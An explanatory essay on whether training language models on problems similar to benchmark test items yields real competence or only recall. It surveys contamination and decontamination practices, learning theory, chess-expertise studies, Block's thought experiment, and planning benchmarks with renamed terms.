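# Whether training on problems similar to test items is legitimate learning

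## What is disputed, and the terms needed to follow it

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can then answer questions, write code or do arithmetic. Researchers compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. GSM8K, for instance, consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Developers know the popular benchmarks well and often train their models on many problems that are similar but not identical to the test items, which tends to raise scores.

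Suppose a model has trained on thousands of arithmetic word problems and now solves one it has never seen. Some people find it obvious that the model has learned to reason with quantities, in the sense a teacher would mean when saying so of a child, and others find it obvious that it hasn't. They disagree partly because training problems can be similar to test items to very different degrees, and partly because people use "legitimate" to mean at least three different things.

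### How similar problems get into training

Training runs in stages. Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published all of its data, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage. In pretraining, the developers train the model to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in trillions of tokens of text, most of it from the web. The next stage, "midtraining", uses a much smaller selection of 100 billion tokens meant to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. Fine-tuning then trains the already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with worked answers. The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks that a program can grade, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. A set of such tasks with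 automatic grading is called an RL environment.

Similar problems enter at all of these stages, very often because developers add them deliberately. Many benchmarks have a training set that anyone may practise on and a separate test set for scoring. For midtraining, Ettinger and colleagues openly report taking each of the 7,500 problems in the training set of MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and generating 100 new, similar problems from it, with solutions both as Python programs and as conversations in English. In a short trial that mixed this material half and half with web text, the model's score rose by 13.2 points on MATH and by 13.9 on GSM8K. An earlier model in the same family was trained on material even closer to its target benchmark. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) openly describes 28 million tokens of synthetic mathematics "designed specifically to improve performance on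 GSM8K" as well as raw calculation.

Fine-tuning offers the same opportunity. *OpenMathInstruct-1* (2024) used a model to write many solutions to the training problems of GSM8K and MATH, and kept those that reached the right answer. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) did something similar for agents, which are models that carry out work on a computer by issuing commands. They built 1,535 tasks, had a teacher model attempt them, and fine-tuned a smaller model on 2,852 of the recorded attempts. The smaller model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, rose from 46.8% to 60.7%. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) used trial and reward on tasks that experts wrote.

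*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) points out a less visible route. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their pretraining data partly by testing which mixtures did better on benchmarks. A mixture chosen this way can end up rich in egg problems even if nobody wrote any for it. The paper uses a broader term, "training on the test task", for any use of knowledge about the evaluation task during training. The term covers format as well as content, so a model drilled in picking one of four listed options has trained on the test task even if no question in the drill resembled a test question.

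Benchmark items can also enter training data by accident, because developers reuse one another's datasets and some of those datasets began as benchmarks. Flan, a widely reused collection of instructions, consists of benchmark items put into templates. When Ettinger and colleagues searched their candidate midtraining data for benchmark text, they found whole validation and test sets, and they removed over 60,000 training examples from DROP, a reading benchmark. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found a separate leak in Olmo's RL data, which contained at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, word for word. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

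### A ladder of resemblance

A test item might read, "A cook buys 3 boxes of 12 eggs. 5 eggs break. How many eggs are whole?" The answer is 3 × 12 − 5 = 31. Training data might contain any of the following.

| Rung | Text in the training data | Answer | What it has in common with the test item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | A cook buys 3 boxes of 12 eggs. 5 eggs break. How many eggs are whole? | 31 | Everything |
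| Paraphrase | Someone carries home three cartons, a dozen eggs in each, and drops five of the eggs. How many survive? | 31 | Story, numbers and method |
| Other numbers | A cook buys 4 boxes of 10 eggs. 7 eggs break. How many eggs are whole? | 33 | Wording and method |
| Another story | 3 coaches set off with 12 passengers each. 5 passengers get off. How many are still on board? | 31 | Numbers and method |
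| Another multi-step problem | A ticket costs £8 and a child pays half. What do 2 adults and 3 children pay? | 28 | The genre: choose the operations and combine them |
| Textbook passage | To count several equal groups, multiply the number of groups by the size of one group. | – | The arithmetic, with nothing to solve |

All parties agree that a model should not train on the exact duplicate. A model that has only stored "31" as the answer to that string of words gets the mark without doing any arithmetic, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat it as agreed that test data should never appear in training. No one objects to training on the textbook passage, because a model with no exposure to arithmetic would have no arithmetic skill to test.

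The dispute is about the middle cases. A model trained on the paraphrase can still answer correctly by recalling "31", provided it matches the two texts. If the numbers differ, the stored answer is wrong, and only the procedure of multiplying and then subtracting carries over. People disagree about whether a procedure tied to one sentence pattern amounts to arithmetic or to filling in three blanks on a form. The coach problem has a different sentence pattern too, so a model that uses it to solve the egg problem must somehow treat passengers leaving and eggs breaking as the same operation, which looks much more like what teachers hope for.

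Spiesberger and colleagues define a semantic duplicate by its function, which cuts across these rungs. It is a training example that is worded differently from a test item, but learning to solve it is enough to solve the item. Taken at face value, this definition covers the paraphrase, the changed numbers and probably the coaches. It also covers a harder problem that contains the test item, which has no rung on the ladder. An example is the same egg problem with an added question about how much the whole eggs would sell for at 20p each. An easier problem that contains only part of the item ("how many eggs are in 3 boxes of 12?") does not count. Spiesberger and colleagues found semantic duplicates at every training stage of Olmo 3 that they searched.

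Some developers deliberately generate variants of existing problems by changing the numbers or the story. For *TinyGSM*, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 one GSM8K-style problem at a time and had it write ten more, reworded and no easier than the original. The model was allowed to "change the scenario, story and quantities", so a single variant could have both a new story and new numbers.

Developers also have to decide where on the ladder to stop when they remove test material from their training data, a step known as decontamination. The usual check looks only at wording. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) flagged a training task if it shared any run of 13 tokens with a benchmark task. This kind of check would catch a copy of the 16-word egg problem, but not the version with different numbers, which shares at most seven consecutive words with the original. In *CalibForge*,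 Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) first removed tasks with long exact matches. They then replaced all numbers with a placeholder, cut each text into overlapping five-token pieces, and removed tasks if the proportion of pieces shared by the two texts, out of all the distinct pieces in either, was above a threshold. With the numbers masked, the two egg problems are identical, so this filter would drop the second. They also looked for structural signs, such as tests with the same functions, because they expected some contamination to remain even when surface details changed.

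The developers of Nemotron 3.5 Super filtered training tasks by source material. They removed tasks that used the same chart or document as a benchmark item, and excluded software tasks from code repositories that the software benchmarks use. They also ran the 13-word check and tested it by planting 28 training passages in benchmark items. The check found all 28, which is good evidence that it catches copies, but the test doesn't show whether it would catch the similarity between the coaches and eggs problems. The coaches problem would very likely pass all these filters.

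### Distribution, held-out items and transfer

A distribution is the range of problems, with their frequencies, from which training or test items come. A problem is in-distribution when it is typical of that range. For a model trained on ten thousand grade-school word problems, the problem about coaches is in-distribution and a geometry proof is not. Many cases are harder to classify. An egg problem with an irrelevant sentence about the colour of the boxes may be atypical of GSM8K, but Liu and colleagues also generated problems with irrelevant information, and the sentence would not be unusual for a model trained on those. Developers can widen the training distribution by adding problems to it, so whether a problem is "outside the distribution" depends on what a particular model was trained on.

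A held-out item is a test item whose text and known duplicates are absent from the training under study. The model may still have seen the item in earlier training. Spiesberger and colleagues split benchmarks in half, fine-tuned a model on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both. They had to add a warning about ZebraLogic because many of the puzzles held out from fine-tuning had already leaked into the model's earlier RL data.

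Transfer is improvement on one kind of problem caused by practice on another. The rise on GSM8K after practice on MATH-like problems may be a case of transfer, but Ettinger and colleagues measured it against the model's score before the trial, so some of the rise may come simply from more training. Spiesberger and colleagues call the opposite pattern shallow generalization, where gains reach the held-out items of the same benchmark but not related benchmarks. Practice on egg problems would generalize shallowly if it raised scores on the rest of GSM8K but not on another collection of word problems.

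### Three questions in one word

"Legitimate" can mean that training on similar problems breaks no rule. In that sense, it is fairly clearly legitimate. The rule forbids training on test items, and benchmark makers publish training sets so that people will use them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues state that training on the test task "is not a malpractice". The rule is sometimes broken unintentionally, as with the ZebraLogic puzzles.

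Asking whether such training is legitimate may also mean asking whether the model acquires competence, and no rule can settle that. Ettinger and colleagues found a plain breach with no visible benefit. The test items of GSM8K had leaked completely into their uncleaned data, yet the model trained on that data did worse on GSM8K than the model trained on the cleaned version. They suggest that this happened because the leaked copies had a different format from the test, an explanation they take from the developers of Marin, another open model. On DROP and some other benchmarks, the cleaned data gave lower scores, as one would expect. But the cleaning had removed the benchmarks' training examples along with the test items. Ettinger and colleagues therefore leave open the question in dispute here, which is how much of the drop came from preventing memorization and how much from losing useful practice.

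The remaining question is whether the score supports the conclusion drawn from it, which depends on the conclusion. A high score on held-out egg problems is decent support for expecting the model to solve the next egg problem. It is weaker support for concluding that the model can reason about quantities in general, and if the model practised while its rival did not, it may be no support for calling the model better than the rival. Researchers who study school testing call part of this problem score inflation, meaning a rise in test scores larger than the rise in the mastery that the test should indicate. It can happen without cheating. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues assume that training on the test task is acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but argue that it badly distorts comparisons between models.

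### Four views

Some hold that a model that practises one kind of problem and then solves new problems of that kind is competent at it, and has earned that competence much as a student does before an exam. Others hold that heavy practice produces recall that works only on problems close to those practised. This is similar to what Spiesberger and colleagues, citing the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, call the "approximate retrieval" view, which holds that some outputs blend nearby training documents. The AI researcher François Chollet accepts that such a model has skill, meaning how well a system performs a task, however it learned to do so. But he reserves "intelligence" for how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it was not prepared for. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues hold that scores mislead when models have had unequal preparation, and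 that the solution is train-before-test, which gives every model the same task-specific training before scores are compared.

Only the competence view and the recall view directly contradict each other, because they give opposite accounts of what the model has acquired. Someone who follows Chollet can accept every claim about the eggs and still deny that it shows intelligence. Anyone can accept train-before-test, whatever they think happens inside the model, because it concerns how scores are compared. If gains from practice usually turned out not to extend beyond the benchmark, that would be strong evidence against the competence view, but it would not affect the case for preparing every model equally.

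## The view that practised skill is real competence

The most precise argument that a model can gain real competence through practice, as a student does, comes from the mathematics of machine learning, which defines "learning" without reference to how the learner works.

### Learning as success on new draws

Suppose that problems come from a distribution D, that f(x) is the right answer to problem x, and that h(x) is the model's answer. The model's expected error is the chance that it gets a freshly drawn problem wrong:

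ε(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], for x drawn from D

Nobody can calculate this exactly, because nobody has all the problems. Developers can calculate the empirical error, ε̂(h), which is the share of the training problems that the model gets wrong. The difference between the two is the generalization gap:

gap = ε(h) − ε̂(h)

A program that stores 10,000 egg problems with their answers and guesses at everything else has an empirical error of 0 and an expected error close to 1, so its gap is close to 1. A model that gets 5% of the practised problems wrong and 7% of new ones has a gap of 0.02. Both do well on what they practised, but only the second has learned anything in this sense.

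The computer scientist Leslie Valiant built a theory on this idea in 1984, later called "probably approximately correct" learning. In lecture slides, Zhao (2024) describes it as a way to quantify what it means to learn a concept from samples. The learner must, with high probability, end up with a low error on new draws. Held-out items check this directly. If a model gets 93% of 1,000 randomly drawn held-out problems right, its true success rate is very likely within about two points of that, regardless of how the model works internally.

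Some of the best evidence for this view comes from researchers who use it to criticize benchmarks. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both the practised and unpractised halves. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, training on exact duplicates raised scores by 17 points on the practised half and 9 on the other, so about half of the gain on the practised half seems to have come from memorizing particular items. They call these gains shallow but still consider them generalization, because scores also rose on items with no duplicate in the practice set.

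The argument depends on the held-out items being independent draws, and in practice they often aren't. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's training data for every MBPP problem. They say no one has yet tested a language model with a strict, verified separation between training and test data. A published score may therefore understate the expected error, although this objection concerns the measurement and doesn't challenge the definition.

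### What chess masters have stored

Human experts seem to match problems to a huge store of familiar patterns. This is the usual reply to the objection that low error isn't enough if a model achieves it in much the same way. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, compared a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player looked at a chess position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory on an empty board. Some positions came from the middle of real games and had 24 to 26 pieces. Others were real positions with the pieces rearranged at random.

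On the real middle-game positions, the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares at the first attempt, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. On the random boards, playing strength made no difference and all three did worse than the beginner had on real positions, so the master didn't simply have a better memory.

Chase and Simon's explanation was that everyone can hold only a handful of items in short-term memory, but a master's items are bigger. A castled king with the pawns around it counts as one item, or "chunk", because the master has seen that arrangement many times. They timed the players and counted pieces placed less than two seconds apart as part of the same chunk. Of the master's 77 chunks, 60 were pawn chains, castled-king positions or clusters of pieces of one colour. A common estimate is that masters know around 50,000 such patterns.

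These patterns seem to matter for playing as well as remembering. Chase and Simon cite the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who found that masters consider better moves than weaker players do, but no more of them. On Chase and Simon's account, years of practice replace slow, deliberate reasoning with fast perception.

In a further test in the study, the master recognized the actual game in four of nine positions. He placed 83% of the pieces correctly in those four and 79% in the others. Having seen the exact position before made almost no difference, although familiarity with that kind of position helped him a lot. The language-model results on the two halves of MuSR were similar.

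People accept that a chess master knows chess, even if that knowledge consists of practised patterns. If human mastery is made of such patterns, finding them in a machine doesn't by itself show that the machine lacks mastery.

The study had only one player at each level, and its results don't fit the theory perfectly. Chase and Simon expected all three players to recall about the same number of chunks, but on middle-game positions the master averaged 7.7 and the beginner 5.3. The finding about random boards also needed correcting. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* describes a 1996 meta-analysis in which Fernand Gobet and Simon found that experts have a slight but robust advantage even on these boards. This supports the chunk theory, because a random board will contain a few familiar patterns by chance.

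A more serious problem is that the argument shows only that a store of patterns can be part of mastery, not that every such store amounts to mastery. A model's patterns might be much cruder than a chess player's. The results with random boards also make it harder to claim broad competence, since most of the master's advantage disappeared along with the familiar patterns.

### The difficulty of drawing a line

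Defenders of practice also challenge their critics to say how closely teaching material can resemble a test item before it stops being education. A textbook passage on multiplication is fine. Presumably it is still fine with a worked example added, then a second with different numbers, then a third that happens to be about eggs. Teachers add such examples every day, and no single step seems to turn teaching into cheating until the test item itself appears.

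Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that people want language models to answer questions and solve problems, not only to predict the next token, and that much legitimate research tries to close the gap between the two. They ask why training shouldn't use what developers know about the tasks a model will face.

The forum post *Learned helplessness about “teaching to the test”* argues that the trouble lies with predictable tests. If children are meant to learn the multiplication table up to 10 × 10, but the official test always asks for 5 × 5 and 7 × 8, teachers who want good results will drill those two answers and neglect the rest. If the test picks its problems at random each year, the best way to prepare is to teach the whole table. For benchmarks, this suggests that practice is harmless, and even desirable, when the items are drawn at random from the full range of problems that people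 care about. One commenter objects that tests also measure test-taking skills, which a teacher can improve without teaching any of the subject. How much such coaching raises people's scores is an empirical question.

The continuity argument is weaker than it seems. Evening and night are different even though no particular minute separates them. Training on a paraphrase of every test item is likewise very different from training on a textbook, even if a long series of small steps connects the two.

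Some evidence also suggests that the effect of practice drops sharply once the training texts are no longer duplicates of test items. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained on MuSR duplicates, exact copies and reworded versions gave similar gains. When they trained instead on the non-duplicate texts in Olmo 3's corpus that were most similar to MuSR items, accuracy barely changed. This isn't a strong reply to the continuity argument, because those texts weren't close to the test items. The best match in the corpus scored only about 0.4 on a similarity measure where identical texts score 1, and a manual check found no MuSR-like problems. The experiment therefore compared duplicates with texts quite unlike the test items, and didn't test the problems of intermediate similarity that are in dispute.

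### Block's machine

A pupil could pass the random multiplication test by memorizing all 100 answers, and most teachers would be happy with that. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds conversations the same way. Two people can type only so many sentences in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is enormous but finite. Block supposes that a large team writes down every one in which one party's replies all make sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the person replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

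The machine gives a sensible answer to anything anyone types, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". The intelligence on display belongs to the people who wrote the list. He compares it to a man who plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The moves are brilliant, but they are not evidence of the man's own ability at chess.

Block's machine is a problem for anyone who defines competence as low expected error. Its error is zero on any distribution of conversations, so by that definition nothing could be more competent. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami argues against Block that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. If he is right, a definition based on performance might still work, but it would have to include more than whether each reply is sensible.

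Most defenders of practised skill would rather say that a trained model isn't like Block's machine. The machine never meets a new item, because every conversation is already on its list. A model that solves held-out items can't be looking them up, and it couldn't store a complete list anyway. Block discusses an estimate of 10^1500 strings for an hour's conversation, more than the number of particles in the universe. Even adding two ten-digit numbers allows nearly 10^20 possible pairs, far more than any current model could store one by one. If a model reliably adds random pairs correctly, it must have compressed them into something more general, such as a procedure for adding.

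Block's reply to a slightly different argument applies here too. Some AI researchers proposed that intelligence means giving sensible responses without an exponential explosion of search. Block replied that this adds a condition on what happens inside the machine, which concedes his main point. Anyone who appeals to compression has likewise accepted that the right answers aren't enough, and that it matters how the model produced them.

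He also suggested that engineers could shrink the machine with memory-saving tricks that don't make it smarter. This point matters more for language models than the size of the full table, because a compressed rule can be general in one respect and narrow in another. The rule "multiply the first two numbers and subtract the third" fits in a single line and solves millions of egg problems that no one has written down, but it gives the wrong answer if two whole boxes fall on the floor instead of two eggs. Success on held-out items is good evidence that the model has found some general rule, but it doesn't show how general the rule is.

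Block says that if engineers built a machine with general ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence doesn't belong to the parents. He objects to a machine whose every answer someone worked out beforehand, not to trained machines as such. By that standard, a model that recalls "31" from a paraphrase of the egg problem is repeating someone else's answer, while one that solves a new problem with new numbers is not.

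### Why the guarantee ends with the practised range

The two egg rules also show a gap in the argument from learning theory, which relies on training and test problems coming from the same distribution. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) studied what can be guaranteed when the distributions differ. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on one group's email and then used by someone else.

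Their theorem covers yes-or-no decisions, such as marking a proposed answer right or wrong. Write εₛ for the expected error on the practised distribution, Dₛ, and εₜ for the expected error on the new one, Dₜ. Leaving aside a term for estimating the distance from limited samples, the theorem states that:

εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½ d(Dₛ, Dₜ) + λ

The first term on the right is the error on practised problems, which can be estimated from held-out items. The second, ½ d, depends on the distance between the distributions. Any two rules the model could have learned disagree at some rate on practised problems and at some rate on new ones, and ½ d is the largest difference between those rates over all pairs of rules. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single rule achieves on the two distributions. If λ is large, no single rule does well on both, and practice on the first distribution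 can't be expected to produce a good rule for the second. This would happen with the spam filter if the new user had very different ideas about what counts as spam.

In the egg case λ is zero, because working out what the story describes and doing the right arithmetic is correct everywhere, but the distance d can still be large. Suppose some eggs break in every practised problem, while whole boxes fall in most of the new ones. Suppose also that the correct rule and the "multiply, then subtract" rule agree on all the practised problems but give different marks on 80% of the new ones. Then ½ d is at least 0.8, so for a model with an error of 2% on practised problems, the theorem's upper bound on its error on new ones is at least 82%. Both rules fit the practised problems equally well, so we can't tell from the model's excellent score on them which rule it learned.

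Large language models can represent a vast number of rules, so pairs like this will nearly always exist when the new problems differ noticeably from the practised ones. Developers can widen the practised range, perhaps until it covers every common task, but the guarantee still won't apply to problems outside that range.

The theorem gives only an upper limit on the error, so a model without the guarantee may still succeed. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested this with a machine version of the strange chess boards. They trained a 270-million-parameter model to copy the moves of Stockfish, a strong chess program, on over 500 million positions from online games. They first removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one kind than the starting set allows, such as three queens, or two bishops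 on squares of the same colour.

On ordinary test positions, the model always made legal moves and matched Stockfish's first choice 56% of the time. On positions with extra pieces, 97% of its moves were legal, but it matched Stockfish only 30% of the time. Mészáros and colleagues also made up much stranger boards, with as many as 15 white knights. On these, 90% of its moves were legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice and 14% were among Stockfish's top ten. White probably has many winning moves on such boards, so these figures may exaggerate how badly the model played. Even so, its ability to make legal moves carried over much better than its ability to choose good ones, and no one could have predicted this from its results on ordinary positions.

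## The view that heavy practice yields recall within a familiar range

People who hold the recall view expect language models to falter on unfamiliar problems, much as the chess model did on strange boards. They say that a model that has practised heavily on problems like a benchmark's has acquired a large store of solution patterns and some ability to match a new problem to a pattern and adjust the pattern to fit, rather than the ability the benchmark is named for, such as planning or mathematical reasoning. In their view, this works on problems similar to the practised ones but fails on less similar ones.

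A pattern, such as the "multiply, then subtract" rule, can be much more general than a stored answer. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explained GPT-4-era exam results this way, telling VentureBeat that a model can find the most similar patterns of "reasoning" in the text it has memorized and adapt them to the question, which works in some cases and not in others. Her claim is stronger than Chollet's, since he grants that the model has the skill.

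The claim can be tested with two problems that are equally hard for anyone who has the ability, one of a familiar kind and one not. A model with the ability should do about equally well on both, while a model that relies on recall should do much worse on the unfamiliar one.

### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, has developed this view in most detail. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he describes what a language model does as "approximate retrieval". It rebuilds a likely continuation of the prompt word by word, whereas a database returns a stored record exactly. The rebuilt text mixes material from many sources, so it can garble an answer that appeared many times in the training data. It can also contain sentences that nobody has written before, so on this account new wording is not evidence of reasoning.

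Kambhampati doesn't dismiss the use of patterns, which mathematicians also rely on, but he thinks a shortcut counts as reasoning only if whoever uses it can also establish from first principles that the result is right. His example is the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The answers may have revealed something about the first candidates asked. Today a good answer mostly shows that the candidate has studied a bank of interview questions, and a language model can study a far larger bank than any candidate.

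Fine-tuning a model on planning problems with their solutions may well improve its guesses, but he says the training only converts planning into retrieval and doesn't prove that the model can plan.

His main test is to rename the objects and actions in a problem. In Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle, the solver moves stacked blocks one at a time until they match a goal arrangement. The prompt states all the rules, so replacing the names with unrelated words leaves the puzzle just as hard for any program that works from the rules. (This would be unfair with the egg problem, because a reader who doesn't know what "break" means can't know to subtract.) If a model finds solutions through their resemblance to familiar text, it should do much worse after the renaming.

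Renaming the terms in a problem did hurt the models of the time. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested models on 600 small Blocksworld problems from PlanBench, their planning benchmark, and on a renamed copy of each. GPT-4 solved 34.6% of the originals but only one of the 600 renamed problems. Llama 3.1 405B, the best of the ordinary language models, fell from 62.6% to 0.8%. Even when the prompt explained how to translate the new words back into the old ones, GPT-4 solved only about 10% of the renamed problems, which makes it unlikely that it could plan and failed only because the words were unfamiliar.

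Other evidence from that period points the same way but doesn't control for difficulty as well. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told VentureBeat that GPT-4 might be drawing on something very close to the test problems. It had done very well on programming-contest problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. In *Line Goes Up?*, Fodor (2025) cites a benchmark on which GPT-4 answered 65% of the published physics questions correctly but only 26% of freshly generated ones. In both cases, the newer problems may have been harder.

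Results from reasoning models, which write long intermediate text before answering, fit this view less clearly. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the original Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. In case the earlier renaming had leaked into the training data, Valmeekam and colleagues also made a version with random strings, and o1-preview solved 37.3% of those problems. They acknowledged a huge improvement and wrote that o1 seemed to have been trained as an "approximate reasoner".

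Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, then explained how RL could produce such gains while the model still relied on retrieval. At first, the program that checks the answers separates right ones from wrong ones. After many rounds, the model tends to produce attempts that the checker would have passed. They called this "compiling reasoning into retrieval", and added that training has to repeat the process because a model trained on multiplications of one size quickly gets worse on larger ones. They wrote that it was still unsettled whether reasoning models have moved beyond approximate retrieval.

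Compiling in this sense is quite similar to what Chase and Simon thought happens to chess masters, whose practice replaces slow deliberation with fast perception. If masters compile too, compiling can't be what separates recall from mastery. A chess master who meets an unusual position can presumably still work it out slowly, so the more important question is what a model does when none of its compiled patterns fit.

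### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now leads Safe Superintelligence, came to a related view by considering why models do very well on hard evaluations while their economic impact lags far behind. He discussed this puzzle with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025), where he described asking a model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, and when the user points this out, it brings back the first.

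Sutskever offers two possible explanations for why models score so much better on evaluations than they perform in real use. One is that RL may make models too narrowly focused. The other concerns how developers choose what to train on. They hardly had to choose in pretraining, because they used everything, but for RL they have to decide which tasks to build. Sutskever hears that all the companies have teams producing new RL environments. People on those teams want the model to look good on release, so they ask what training would help with the evaluations. He thinks they do this inadvertently. This could explain the gap if models also generalize poorly.

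Patel suggested two remedies: developers could build a wider range of environments, or look for a way of training in which learning one thing improves performance on others. Sutskever replied with an analogy about two students. One decides to become the best competitive programmer, practises for 10,000 hours, memorizes all the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other thinks competitive programming is cool, practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does really well. Sutskever asked which would have the better career, and Patel chose the second.

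Sutskever agreed, saying that models are like the student with 10,000 hours of practice, "but even more". Developers collect every competitive programming problem they can find, generate variations, and train models on them all. He finds it intuitive that skill gained through that much preparation wouldn't necessarily carry over to other things.

Patel then asked what the other student had been doing before the 100 hours. Sutskever answered that such people have the "it factor", and that he had known a student like this as an undergraduate. Patel suggested that pretraining might already amount to 10,000 hours of practice, since so much of the practice is in the text. Sutskever said it's very hard to tell how a model relies on its pretraining data, and that he didn't think pretraining had a human equivalent.

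He came closer to explaining "it" later in the interview. A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less than the model, but understands it more deeply. Evolution might explain why people see and move so well, but it can hardly have prepared them for mathematics or programming. He inferred that people probably have a better general way of learning, and said he had ideas about what it is but couldn't discuss them freely.

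Sutskever's analogy is weaker than it seems because the two students differ in talent as well as practice. Anyone who does really well after 100 hours learns unusually fast, and that alone would predict a better career. Nothing in the story suggests that the long practice did any harm, or that the gifted student would have a worse career after practising more. The other student also has real skill, as one of the best at competitive programming. The story does support the claim that a score is weaker evidence of a person's other abilities the more practice went into it. Someone who thinks practised skill is real competence can accept this. Finding out how closely models resemble the heavily practised student requires measurements, and Sutskever offers none.

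### Ryle on drill and training

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished drill from training. Drill, in his sense, imposes repetition until the response is automatic, as when a recruit learns to slope arms or a child learns the multiplication table. Training includes plenty of drill, but it also uses criticism and example to develop the pupil's own judgement, which a soldier needs for shooting or reading maps. He argued that each performance of a habit formed by drill copies the last, while a trained person keeps learning, so each performance can change the next.

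Ryle says that to decide whether a soldier hit the bull's-eye by luck or skill, we should look at what happens when the wind strengthens, the range changes or the target moves. A skilled soldier will still hit on or near the bull's-eye, and after a miss the next few shots will probably get closer.

By this standard GPT-4 had been drilled in Blocksworld, since changing the names in the problems was enough to ruin its performance. The model in Sutskever's bug example also fails, because correcting it brings it no closer to the target. Valmeekam and colleagues found a similar lack of judgement in o1-preview when they gave 100 of their problems an impossible goal. The model identified 27% as unsolvable and wrote a full plan that could not work for 54%.

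Long practice isn't necessarily drill, however. In RL, a model tries different approaches and gets a grade for each, which is a crude kind of criticism. Ryle's standard is also a matter of degree. A model that has practised under many conditions will cope with all of them, so a tester has to find one it hasn't practised. And Ryle thought that a skill consists in what someone can do in varied circumstances, not in a special process hidden behind the performance. He would have objected to the claim that a model that adapts to everything is still only retrieving.

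### Renamed problems and newer models

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, repeated the renaming test with newer models, and a 2026 revision added Gemini 3.1 Pro. They generated 360 new problems, 45 from each of eight puzzle families. Many were far harder than those in PlanBench, with up to 477 blocks instead of five. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. In the disguised version, random strings replaced every name. The best conventional planning program in the study, which is unaffected by names, solved 234 problems.

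| Model | Solved with usual names | Solved with random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |

Resemblance to familiar wording can't explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's result, but the model might still have recognized the disguised puzzles. Its written reasoning shows that it regularly identified four of the families from their structure, including Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a grid, and never identified the other four. If recognition explained its success, its scores should have held up better in the families it recognized, but its total fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in those families and from 141 to 134 in the others.

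*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, without help, averaged 97% on four PlanBench sets, with little variation between them. One was the renamed Blocksworld, where GPT-4 had solved a single problem. This result is weaker evidence because that set had been public for years and could have been in the training data.

A supporter of the recall view can still raise two doubts about the results of Corrêa and colleagues. Outsiders don't know what Gemini trained on, and it may have practised on many planning problems with scrambled names. Its written reasoning may also not reflect how it reached its answers. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kambhampati's lab replaced a model's correct reasoning text with incorrect or irrelevant text without worsening its performance on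 a formal task. A model might therefore draw on a familiar puzzle without mentioning it. Even so, the original prediction that renaming would cripple these models was wrong for the best of them.

### What would refute the view

Supporters can explain gains on held-out items fairly easily by saying that the model has stored moderately general patterns. This would account for the fine-tuning experiments on duplicates, where scores rose on unpractised items from the same benchmark but mostly not on related benchmarks. But this explanation brings supporters closer to the competence view. A pattern that solves every new problem within some range is a correct procedure for that range, and calling it "recall" adds only that the range is limited, which is also true of human skills.

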